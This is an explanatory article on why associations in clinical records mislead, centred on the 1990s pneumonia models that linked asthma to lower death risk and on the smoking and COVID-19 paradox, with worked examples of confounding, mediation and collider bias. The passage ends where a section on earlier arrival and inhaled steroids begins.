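# Misleading associations in clinical data: asthma and pneumonia deaths, smoking and COVID-19

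## How an association in patient records can mislead

Hospitals, general practices and insurers keep records of patients' illnesses, treatments and outcomes. Researchers search these records for patterns that help doctors identify patients in danger. Some of these patterns are real but are poor guides to action. Two often-cited examples are the association between asthma and pneumonia deaths and the association between smoking and COVID-19.

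*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program from the mid-1990s that analyzed the records of pneumonia patients and produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger to these patients, and the project was meant to find low-risk patients who didn't need to be admitted to hospital.

In 2020, a model built from the records of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom showed a lower rate of death from COVID-19 among smokers than among nonsmokers. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some policymakers took this to mean that smoking protects, and that France nearly left smokers out of its policies for shielding vulnerable people.

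### What a prediction model is fitted to do

Both sets of records are observational data, meaning that no experiment assigned people their treatment or exposure. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, call this a like-with-like comparison. Groups in observational records may not be alike. Smokers differ from nonsmokers in age, sex and income, and patients on a drug usually take it because a doctor thought they needed it. Researchers still use records, often because they have no alternative. For example, nobody could ethically assign people to smoke.

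A prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a new patient's chance of an outcome from data on past patients. Developers supply the past patients' inputs (age, blood pressure, earlier diagnoses) and known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The developers then check the model, preferably on patients left out of the fitting. One check is calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients with a predicted 10% risk of death die. Another check is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not.

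A model can pass both checks even if none of its inputs causes the outcome. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, yellow fingertips may predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing the fingers would not help the gums. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) write in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* that an earlier hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death among patients with heart failure, "but nobody would suggest that we stop hospitalizing people". They argue that once experts have chosen the inputs and the outcome, an algorithm can find the best mapping from one to the other with no further expert knowledge. Estimating an effect is different because it depends on assumptions about what causes what, and no accuracy score computed from the data can check those assumptions.

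Researchers usually report the associations in such models as odds ratios or hazard ratios. Suppose a hospital follows two groups of 100 patients for 30 days, and 10 die in group A and 20 in group B. The risks of death are 10% and 20%, so the risk ratio is 0.5. The odds are deaths divided by survivors, which gives 10/90, or 0.11, in group A and 20/80, or 0.25, in group B. Dividing group A's odds by group B's gives an odds ratio of 0.44, where 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio makes the difference between the groups look somewhat larger than the risk ratio does. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If one patient had died in group A and two in group B, the odds ratio would be 0.495. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) suggest treating the two measures as roughly equal when fewer than about 10% of people in every subgroup have the outcome.

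A hazard ratio compares the death rates of two groups over time. Each patient contributes the days until death or the end of follow-up. If deaths occur at a steady rate, group A accumulates about 2,850 patient-days and group B about 2,690. The death rates are then 3.5 and 7.4 per 1,000 patient-days, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.47. All these figures describe a difference between the groups, but none of them shows why the groups differ.

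### Three patterns behind an association

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to reason about why an association exists. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first may affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect. Three patterns, each with three variables, explain most misleading associations. The important feature of each pattern is the effect of adjusting for the middle variable, which means comparing only people who have the same value of it. Researchers adjust by restricting a study to one group, splitting the data into groups, or including the variable in a statistical model.

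People who carry a cigarette lighter get lung cancer more often than people who don't. The diagram is lighter ← smoking → lung cancer, with no arrow between the lighter and the cancer. Smoking is a confounder here, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. Adjusting for smoking removes the association. In Hernán and Robins's version of the example, carrying a lighter does not predict lung cancer among nonsmokers.

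Confounders are harder to spot in a clinic. The PREDICT model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) entered a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her estimated risk was 15%, and it fell to 11% when they changed only the medication entry to "no". The lower estimate is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication. A likely explanation is that an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, which the model does not include, leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also raises the risk of disease. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and the developers could correct for it by adjusting for the earlier diagnosis if they had the data.

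A researcher can miss a real effect by adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. For example, aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by making blood platelets less likely to clump, so clumping is a mediator. People with little clumping have a low risk whether or not aspirin is the reason. If a researcher studies only these people, and aspirin works by no other route, users and non-users will have the same rate of heart disease and the drug will appear to have no benefit. Adjusting for a mediator makes sense only when the researcher wants to know what the exposure does by other routes.

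In both the lighter and aspirin examples, the association vanishes after adjustment. The adjusted figure is the right estimate of the effect for lighters but badly wrong for aspirin. A researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the three columns of numbers alone, and has to know already that smoking leads people to carry lighters and that aspirin acts on platelets.

**A common effect.** *Causal diagrams to evaluate sources of bias*, a chapter by Fox, Arah and colleagues for people who review cancer studies for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), describes an imaginary trial that assigns people at random to ski often or never. Skiing has no effect on cancer, and the two are unrelated among the participants as a whole. But skiing accidents and cancer both put people in hospital (skiing → hospital ← cancer). A skier in hospital may well have come in with a broken leg,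 while a non-skier must have come in for another reason, possibly cancer. If the researchers analyse only the participants who went to hospital, skiing therefore seems to prevent cancer.

Hospital admission is a collider, a variable affected by two others. Adjusting for it produces an association between those two where there was none, a distortion called collider bias. Randomisation does not prevent the bias in this example, because it arises afterwards, when the researchers choose whom to analyse. Drawing all the data from a hospital has the same effect as adjusting for admission in a formula. Adjusting for a consequence of the collider can also cause the bias. Hernán and Robins give the example of a diuretic that doctors prescribe after diagnosing heart disease. Restricting a study to people on the drug creates an association between the separate causes of heart disease, much as restricting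 it to people with the disease would.

A variable can have more than one causal role. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight is associated with a higher risk of death in infancy, so birthweight looks like an intermediate step between smoking and infant death. It is also a collider, because low birthweight has other causes, some of them more dangerous than smoking. A small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those causes, so among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. Hernán and colleagues cite this "birthweight paradox" as a result of adjusting for a variable that the exposure affects. An algorithm that picks variables by strength of association would probably pick birthweight.

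Chance can also produce associations. A larger study shrinks these, but not the distortions described above, so an estimate based on seventeen million records can be wrong even though it is very precise.

### Three questions about the same records

A patient's "risk" could mean the risk with no treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, or something else. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Prediction meets causal inference*, and add that for many published models nobody can tell which is meant. The asthma and smoking cases involve three questions that need to be kept separate.

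- Who will die if care continues as it is? The answer is the **risk under current care**: the chance of the outcome if patients go on being treated as they were in the data.
- Who would die if doctors gave, or withheld, a particular treatment? The answer is the **risk under a stated treatment**.
- What does an exposure such as smoking do to the risk? The answer is an **effect**, a comparison between the risk with the exposure and the risk without it for the same people.

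Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can lie. Suppose that of every 100 people with asthma who develop pneumonia, 95 go to intensive care and 5 stay at home. Suppose also that the two groups are equally ill to begin with, and that 4% die in intensive care and 24% at home. The risk under current care mixes the two in proportion to how often each happens:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

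Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. A model that predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 11% for the rest is then exactly right for the hospitals that supplied its data, and it would pass any test on new patients from them. Now suppose a hospital adopts the model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. Its patients with asthma then die at a rate of 24%, because the model predicts risk under current care and the hospital needed the risk under home treatment. The model's output doesn't show the effect of intensive care, which lowers the death rate of patients with asthma by 20 percentage points.

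This example assumes that the two groups were equally ill. In real records, doctors send the sicker patients to intensive care, so the death rate among those who stayed at home understates what it would be if everyone stayed at home. Splitting the data by treatment does not correct this, and the methods that try to correct it need their own assumptions.

Doctors in the United Kingdom consult QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins but did not account for whether they began later. The estimates therefore reflect the risk in a population where some people went on to take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) warn that a doctor who reads such an estimate as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may not treat some patients who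 need treatment.

A high predicted risk under current care can also mislead. It does not show that more aggressive treatment would lower the risk, because the data contain no prediction for that treatment. Once doctors act on the predictions, current care changes and the old figures may no longer be accurate, which van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call the prediction paradox. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, trace the difficulty to developers of clinical models selecting and combining variables for predictive accuracy, which is a different goal from predicting outcomes under a hypothetical treatment.

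A lower death rate among smokers, after adjustment for the other variables in a model, may help to forecast deaths, but it does not by itself show how smoking affects the risk of death. A smoker deciding whether to quit needs to know how their own risk would differ between quitting and continuing to smoke. The model instead compares different people, after adjusting for their other recorded differences. If those include lung disease, which smoking can cause, the comparison may leave out part of the harm that smoking does.

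### Misleading without being spurious

A **misleading association** is a pattern in the data that leads to a wrong decision or belief, whatever its cause. A **spurious association** is one that does not arise from one variable's effect on the other, such as the link between lighters and lung cancer, or between skiing and cancer among hospital patients. A spurious association can still be useful for prediction. For example, a life insurer could sensibly charge people with lighters more. Griffith, Morris and colleagues note in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020) that confounding can improve a model's predictions, as long as the new patients come from a population with the same causal structure.

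The association between asthma and lower pneumonia mortality may reflect a real effect of having asthma. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that doctors asked about the rule thought it was probably "a true pattern in the data". They explained that patients with asthma seek help sooner and get faster and more aggressive treatment. The causal chain would be asthma → prompt, intensive care → survival, which has the same structure as aspirin's effect on heart disease through platelets. If the doctors were right, asthma improves survival through the behaviour of patients and hospitals, not through any effect on the lungs. The association would then not be spurious, and would mislead only if someone used it to decide who gets that care.

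Caruana concludes that the same model can be right for one user and dangerous for another. An insurance company estimating how much money to set aside should use the lower figure for asthma, because its customers will keep receiving the usual care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. In an earlier paper, he and his colleagues wrote more bluntly that models trained on these records "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk", when people with asthma have a much higher risk "if not hospitalized". The two accounts are consistent because the lower figure describes risk under current care, while the earlier paper's claim is about risk without hospitalization.

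All this depends on the doctors' explanation, which the rule alone cannot confirm. Suppose instead that hospitals admitted people with asthma for mild pneumonia and other people only for severe pneumonia. In hospital records, the patients with asthma would then have milder cases on average, and they would die less often even if their treatment were no better than anyone else's. Admission would be a collider, and the association would be at least partly spurious.

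## What the 1990s pneumonia models learned about asthma

The asthma rule came out of the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which doctors and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia had put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. The team wanted to identify patients with community-acquired pneumonia (caught outside hospital) whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a model for doctors to consult when they were unsure whether to admit a patient, ideally one simple enough to work out on a sheet of paper. The model could recommend some unnecessary hospital stays, but it had to recommend home treatment for very few patients who needed hospital care.

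### The hospital records

The team used a commercial database of patients from 78 hospitals in 23 states, covering July 1987 to December 1988. They selected 14,199 adults who had come from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as the main diagnosis, excluding anyone who had HIV or had been in hospital within the previous week. They fitted their models to a random 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. Clinicians selected 46 of the more than 250 recorded findings (47 according to the 1995 paper) as possible predictors of death, including age, blood pressure, blood tests, X-ray results and whether the patient had asthma.

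In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explain that the database used zero for both normal values and values missing from the patient's chart. A "no" for asthma could therefore mean that the patient didn't have it or that nobody had recorded it. The coding also affected some measurements, such as heart rate. When Caruana and colleagues returned to these records two decades later, they found a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients and none between 40 and 120.

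The findings were also the most abnormal ones from each patient's first 48 hours in hospital. The project was meant to help doctors at admission. Emergency doctors usually have the same kinds of information, but some of the recorded values would have come from the second day. If a patient got worse overnight, the data included the worse values. A model may therefore perform better in tests on these records than it would in an emergency department.

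The most serious limitation was that every patient in the database had been admitted to hospital. To use the models to decide who could stay at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption and explained that testing it by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be unethical, because some severely ill people would end up at home. If people with asthma survived because hospitals treated them quickly and intensively, the assumption was wrong for them.

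### How the rule learner worked

One of the team's methods was a rule learner, which produces statements of the form "if a patient has these features, predict this outcome". A program called RL found candidate rules, and a second program, Optimizer, chose among them. Ambrosino and colleagues print two of the learner's rules. One classes patients under 23 as low risk if the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5, and the other classes patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk.

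1. RL began with general conditions and moved to more specific ones. It kept a rule if the rule's strength, a score based on its right and wrong predictions for the training patients, passed a threshold and if the rule covered at least one new patient. For the 1997 study the team ran RL with four different thresholds and pooled the results, which gave 738 rules.
2. Optimizer put the strongest rule at the top of a list. It then scored the remaining rules again, giving more weight to patients whom the listed rules had classified wrongly, and added the best one. It repeated this until it had ordered the rules.
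3. Optimizer tried the list at every length, starting with no rules at all, and kept the version whose errors on the training patients had the lowest total cost. The researchers set the cost of each kind of error in advance.
4. When the finished model met a new patient, every rule that applied cast a vote, weighted by its strength. If no rule applied, or the vote was a tie, the model classed the patient as high risk.

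The model was first trained with equal penalties for wrongly calling a patient low risk and wrongly calling one high risk. It classed 98.9% of the test patients as low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. It was correct for about 90% of patients but useless for deciding whom to send home. The researchers then made the penalty for a wrong "low risk" 30 times as large as the penalty for a wrong "high risk". The new model classed 1,521 patients, about 35% of the total, as low risk, and 15 of them died. The project's clinicians considered this 1% death rate acceptable, although the model's overall accuracy had fallen to 45%.

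A rule about asthma would have been one of many votes in such a model. The lists that Optimizer selected in 1997 contained between 90 and 427 rules, and a patient with asthma and a systolic pressure below 60 could have matched rules that voted for opposite predictions.

### How accurate the models were

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on these patients in 1997. Besides the rule learner, they used:

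- logistic regression, a standard method in medicine that adds up weighted inputs;
- a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums and had about 600 adjustable weights;
- a nearest-neighbour method, which found the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died;
- a simple Bayesian classifier, which treats the findings as independent of one another once the outcome is known;
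- a decision tree with a logistic regression at each branch;
- two methods that search for a network of dependencies among the variables.

The researchers measured how many patients died among those whom a model predicted would survive. When each model predicted survival for about 30% of the test patients, or roughly 1,300 people, fewer than 1.5% of that group died. The researchers repeated the comparison for groups ranging from 10% to 60% of patients, and the error rates of the eight models stayed within one percentage point of each other. They calculated that they would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients to establish a difference between logistic regression and any one of the other methods. The neural network was among the best performers, but it had little advantage over logistic regression on these records.

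A study of different patients produced the much larger lead that accounts of the asthma story often give the neural network, an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. That study, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), covered 2,287 people who had sought care at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax between 1991 and 1994. Some were treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock.

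The best neural network in that study used two techniques that Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell had developed in the 1990s: it was trained to rank patients by risk and, at the same time, to predict related outcomes such as length of stay. It reached an AUC of 0.863 on 686 test patients. The rule learner reached 0.851, which was not significantly lower. Logistic regression reached 0.828 when fitted to 1,200 training patients but only 0.774 when fitted to all 1,601. The researchers suggest that their method of selecting variables may have caused this unexpected drop. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that a hospital had to sacrifice much accuracy for a model it could understand.

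### Where the asthma rule appears

The 1995 paper lists asthma as a variable and does not mention it again. The 1997 paper lists it too, but the only rules it prints are the same two examples, about young patients and low blood pressure. Its closing discussion covers combining models, turning them into paper guidelines and the lack of outpatients in the data, but not asthma. The models in the 2005 study could use both a history of asthma and any admission to intensive care for asthma in the past year. Neither variable is among the 22 in that study's rules or the 102 in its logistic regression, and the conclusions do not discuss asthma.

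The usual source for the rule is a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, published about twenty years after the rule was learned. They print it as a formula in which having asthma implies lower risk, and say only that it came from "one of the pneumonia datasets". The 1987–88 hospital records are the more likely dataset, because the same pattern turned up in them again in 2015. The formula is presumably a paraphrase, since RL's rules assigned patients to a class rather than comparing risk between groups. An earlier printed version may exist. *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999) is about improving rule learners with doctors' knowledge, and a rule that doctors found surprising would have been a natural example.

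Caruana co-authored the 1997 and 2005 papers and worked on the neural networks, so his account is first-hand. In 2017 he recalled that the rule appeared one night and that the team asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors' reply is known from such recollections, which differ. The 2015 paper states as fact that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care. In the 2017 account, the doctors thought that most of these patients probably went straight into hospital, and possibly into intensive care. The 46 variables do not include admission to intensive care, so the models' data could not show how many went there. The introduction to a 2024 interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal is less precise still. It attributes the asthma result to "other similar models" and does not mention the rule learner.

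None of these papers reports how many patients had asthma or what percentage of them died. The best documentary evidence for the pattern is the model Caruana and colleagues fitted to the old records in 2015.

### The 2015 reanalysis

Caruana and colleagues used the same 14,199 patients, with the same division into training and test groups. They wanted an **intelligible model**, one whose use of each variable can be read directly, that was also as accurate as the best opaque methods. Logistic regression is intelligible, but in its basic form it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so every additional year of age changes the score by the same amount. A generalized additive model replaces the fixed weight with a curve, which can stay flat up to one age and rise steeply after another. The researchers also allowed some pairs of variables to act together:

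g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g converts it to log odds, and β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of variables. Age and cancer have such a term because cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients. The program first fitted the single-variable curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they accounted for the remaining errors, and kept ten.

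The model predicts a patient's risk by adding the score from each curve to a baseline, measured in log odds. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of about −2.20. The age curve adds 0.35 for a patient aged 86 and subtracts 0.27 for a patient under 50. If all the other scores are zero, the older patient's total is −1.85, a risk of about 13.6%, and the younger patient's total is −2.47, a risk of about 7.8%.

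The researchers compared this model with simpler ones and with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many small models and are hard to interpret.

| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The models' scores differ by at most about 0.015. Logistic regression used categories that medical experts drew up, such as ages 76 to 79. When the researchers gave the best model the same categories, its score fell by about 0.01, so most of its lead seems to have come from using the measurements in finer detail. The comparison does not include the 1990s neural network, which Caruana and colleagues say had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. That would put it level with the additive model.

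The asthma pattern reappeared in the new model, where having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This finding differs somewhat from the rule, which compared people with asthma to pneumonia patients in general. The additive model estimates what asthma adds to the prediction when the other 45 variables are also in the model, so differences in age or in the recorded vital signs and blood tests do not easily explain the pattern. But the researchers warn against reading any of the curves as a causal effect, partly because adding or removing variables would change the remaining curves.

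Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating further before anyone used the model. Caruana's 2017 account lists chest pain and heart disease, but not chronic lung disease.

What the chest pain variable recorded is also somewhat uncertain. The 1997 paper calls it "pleuritic chest pain", and the other sixteen items of patient history match those in the 2015 list. Pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. If that is what the hospitals recorded, the variable is weak evidence of whether a patient had a long-standing condition and was already seeing doctors for it.

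### Why the neural network never reached a trial

The team planned a clinical trial to test whether predictions made before admission could improve decisions about whom to admit. The neural network was a strong candidate because it was accurate, but the team decided it was too risky to use. They reasoned that if the rule learner had associated asthma with lower risk, a neural network trained on the same data must have done so too.

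This was an inference. Cooper and colleagues had noted in 1997 that it was hard to inspect a trained network to see what it had learned. The team could have entered each patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions, as van Geloven and colleagues later did with blood pressure medication, but none of the papers reports such a check.

The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing the variable or leaving patients with asthma out of the training data, so it alone would not have ruled out the network. They were more worried about dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the network might therefore class them as low risk and recommend against admitting them. Logistic regression had also associated asthma with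 lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it. They went ahead only with intelligible models. The 2015 results lend some support to their caution, since they revealed patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that were already in the data but that the original researchers had not recognised.

None of these sources describes a hospital computer system sending patients with asthma home, though the story is often told that way. The 2015 paper describes this only as a danger that the researchers foresaw. The team never used the neural network on patients, and doctors had admitted everyone in the database years before the team built its models.

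The closest thing to a deployment in these papers is a calculation by Cooper and colleagues (2005). They retrospectively calculated what would have happened to their 686 test patients if doctors had used the newer neural network to decide whom to treat at home. Doctors would have treated 394 patients at home, rather than the 280 they actually did. Five patients in each group had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done just as well at home.

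## Why asthma looked protective

The doctors' explanation for the asthma rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma received faster and more intensive care than other patients, which brought their death rate below everyone else's. Because the models had no information about treatment, the benefit of that care would have appeared in them as an effect of asthma.

The third claim is the easiest to check. None of the 46 variables that Caruana and colleagues list records intensive care, drugs or any other treatment. The closest are whether a patient came through the emergency room, came from a nursing home or was returning to hospital after an earlier stay. If patients with asthma did get better care, and it worked, a model fitted to these variables could not separate the benefit of that care from the effect of asthma itself.

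The first two claims rest on the doctors' judgement, and Caruana says only that asthma patients probably reached care faster. Admission alone can't explain the pattern, because everyone in the database had been admitted. If the doctors were right, the difference came from how soon asthma patients arrived or how the hospital treated them.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that intensive care helps everyone, and that doctors give it to most patients with asthma but few others.

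| | Share given intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 6% | 20% | 7.4% |
| No asthma | 10% | 5% | 12% | 11.3% |

The last column weights each death rate by the share of patients who got that kind of care:

Asthma: 0.90 × 6% + 0.10 × 20% = 7.4%

No asthma: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 12% = 11.3%

Patients with asthma die more often than patients without asthma at each level of care, yet less often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A model with asthma as its only input would give an odds ratio for death of 0.63. Comparing patients within the same level of care would give 1.21 in intensive care and 1.83 in ordinary care.

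Suppose a hospital reads the 7.4% as a sign of low risk and moves 1,000 patients with asthma to ordinary care. Deaths among them would rise from 74 to 200, assuming the patients who used to get intensive care were no sicker than those who didn't. If they were sicker, more than 200 would die.

The reversal also depends on how many patients with asthma get intensive care. With these death rates, asthma looks protective only if the share exceeds 62%. At 30%, about 15.8% of patients with asthma would die, and the model would correctly flag them as high-risk. If asthma did not make pneumonia more dangerous, a smaller difference in care would be enough. With the same death rates as everyone else and 30% in intensive care, 9.9% of patients with asthma would die, which is still below 11.3%. So the more dangerous asthma is, the more patients with asthma must get intensive care for the doctors' explanation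 to hold.

### Mediation and confounding

"Confounding by care pathway" is a loose name for this problem. A care pathway is the usual sequence of decisions and treatments for a given kind of patient. A confounder of asthma's effect would have to cause both asthma and death, and intensive care for pneumonia does not cause asthma. Asthma affects the care a patient receives, and that care affects survival, so care is a mediator, like platelet clumping in the aspirin example.

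In the invented numbers, 18.6% of patients with asthma would die if they got intensive care as rarely as the others, compared with 11.3% of the others. Asthma therefore raises the death rate by 7.3 percentage points through routes other than care. The extra care lowers it by 11.2 points, from 18.6% to 7.4%. The net effect is a reduction of 3.9 points, which is exactly the difference between the two groups in the table. None of that difference is due to confounding, but it would still be a very poor guide to who needs a hospital bed.

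Confounding arises when estimating the effect of intensive care. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients with asthma and 9,000 without. If 5.5% of patients in intensive care die, compared with 12.1% of those in ordinary care, intensive care seems to save 6.6 lives per 100 patients. The true average is 7.7. The simple comparison underestimates the benefit because patients with asthma, who are at higher risk, make up half of the intensive care group but only about 1% of the ordinary care group. Asthma is a confounder because it affects both the choice of care and the chance of death. In a real hospital, the severity of the pneumonia would be a more important confounder.

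Van Geloven and colleagues call effective intensive care the "likely" reason for the pneumonia model's low estimate of risk for patients with asthma. They discuss the model as a case of developers ignoring treatment, separately from their examples of confounding. The distinction affects what a developer should do. Adding intensive care to the model as if it were another confounder would change what the asthma estimate means, but the model still wouldn't reliably estimate the effect of intensive care on a patient with asthma. To estimate that effect, the developer also needs to know how ill patients were when doctors chose their treatment.

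### Asthma and deaths in other studies

The Pittsburgh pattern also appears in other hospital data. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) analysed 2012 United States hospital records for people with pneumonia, urinary tract infections or skin infections, of whom 23,386 had asthma and 203,603 did not. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other diseases, the odds of dying in hospital for patients with asthma were 0.41 times the odds for those without, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.37 to 0.45. Results were similar in records from three other years and from the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals.

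A smaller study in Spain found no such advantage. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) followed 4,079 people with pneumonia over 12 years, of whom 139 had asthma. Those with asthma died about as often as the rest, although they were nine years younger on average and had less severe pneumonia on arrival. With so few asthma patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

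Studies of COVID-19 also disagree. A 2021 review, *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, pooled seven studies with 10,136 hospital patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 for asthma, with an interval of 0.68 to 1.10. By contrast, New York Medical College's announcement *Asthma Found to Have Profound Impact on COVID-19 Patients in New Study* (2024) reported that patients with asthma were five times as likely to die. The analysis covered 339,873 adults in the 2020 edition of the national database that Zein and Erzurum had used. The announcement also states that people with asthma were twice as likely to be hospitalised. Records of hospital patients alone can't show this, so the announcement's figures call for caution.

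Caruana and colleagues had found that chronic lung disease, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk. Cheng, Li and colleagues did not see this pattern in more recent data from Shanghai, covering 11,164 people with bacterial pneumonia (*Comorbidities and their impact on in-hospital mortality in hospitalized adult patients*, 2025). Of those with chronic lung disease, 4.1% died in hospital, compared with 3.4% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Chronic lung disease is a broader category than asthma, and the figures are unadjusted.

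None of these studies shows that asthma is good for people. According to *Trends in asthma and pneumonia-related mortality in the United States*, published in January 2026, people with asthma are two to three times as likely as others to develop pneumonia. Even if only 7.4% of their cases were fatal, against 11.3% for other people, as in the invented example, they would still die of pneumonia 1.3 to 2 times as often. A Korean study from 2022, *Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality*, found that people with both asthma and pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of a comparison group without asthma. The study was not designed to compare them with other pneumonia patients, so they could still have a lower death rate per case of pneumonia.

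### Evidence on intensive care

Later studies of other hospital patients conflict on whether people with asthma go to intensive care more often. *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients* (2022) reports that patients with asthma went to intensive care more often than those without, needed invasive ventilation about as often, and died less often, which fits the doctors' account well. Zein and Erzurum found that patients with asthma had lower odds of admission to intensive care after adjustment (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.64 to 0.99), but they also died less often.

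The most detailed attempt to explain the pattern is *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013), a study of 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Of these patients, 385 had asthma. A severe outcome, defined as death or the need for a high-dependency or intensive care unit, occurred in 11.2% of patients with asthma and 19.8% of the others, an odds ratio of 0.51. At most 11.2% of the patients with asthma therefore went to one of these units, so frequent intensive care does not explain why they did well.

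Even in the 2022 study, only 21% to 31% of patients with asthma went to intensive care, depending on the illness and the season, well below the 62% threshold in the invented example. American hospitals in 1987 may have worked differently, and the threshold depends on the death rates assumed. Still, if asthma made pneumonia much more dangerous, as the doctors believed, intensive care would have had to be very common among these patients to make asthma look protective.

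Better evidence supports the broader claim that doctors treat patients with asthma more aggressively wherever they are in the hospital. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, a study of American patients from 2009, 61% of those with asthma received steroids by mouth or vein, compared with 29% of those without. In the UK hospitals the figures were 46% and 11%, and patients with asthma also received antibiotics and antiviral drugs somewhat more often. But steroids are a standard treatment for asthma attacks, so some of this difference comes from treating the asthma rather than from extra attention to the infection.

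Moderate evidence suggests that intensive care lowers deaths from pneumonia. The Hospitalist reported on a study of more than 1.1 million older Americans admitted with pneumonia between 2010 and 2012, in which borderline candidates for intensive care did better there than on a general ward. Colin Cooke, one of the researchers, wanted a randomised trial to confirm the finding. According to the University of Michigan's *Death & money in the ICU*, the team had yet to work out which patients benefit most, so the study does not show how much patients with asthma would gain.

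A 2021 study of intensive care patients with severe sepsis, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, found that 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. More frequent admission to intensive care can't explain this gap, because all of these patients had been admitted. One possible reason is that doctors sent patients with asthma to intensive care earlier in their illness, in which case the two groups were not equally sick.

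### Earlier arrival and inhaled steroids

Myles and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding one variable at a time to their model and checking how the odds ratio of 0.51 changed. If a variable explained the whole association, the ratio should have risen to about 1. Two variables known before admission changed it noticeably.

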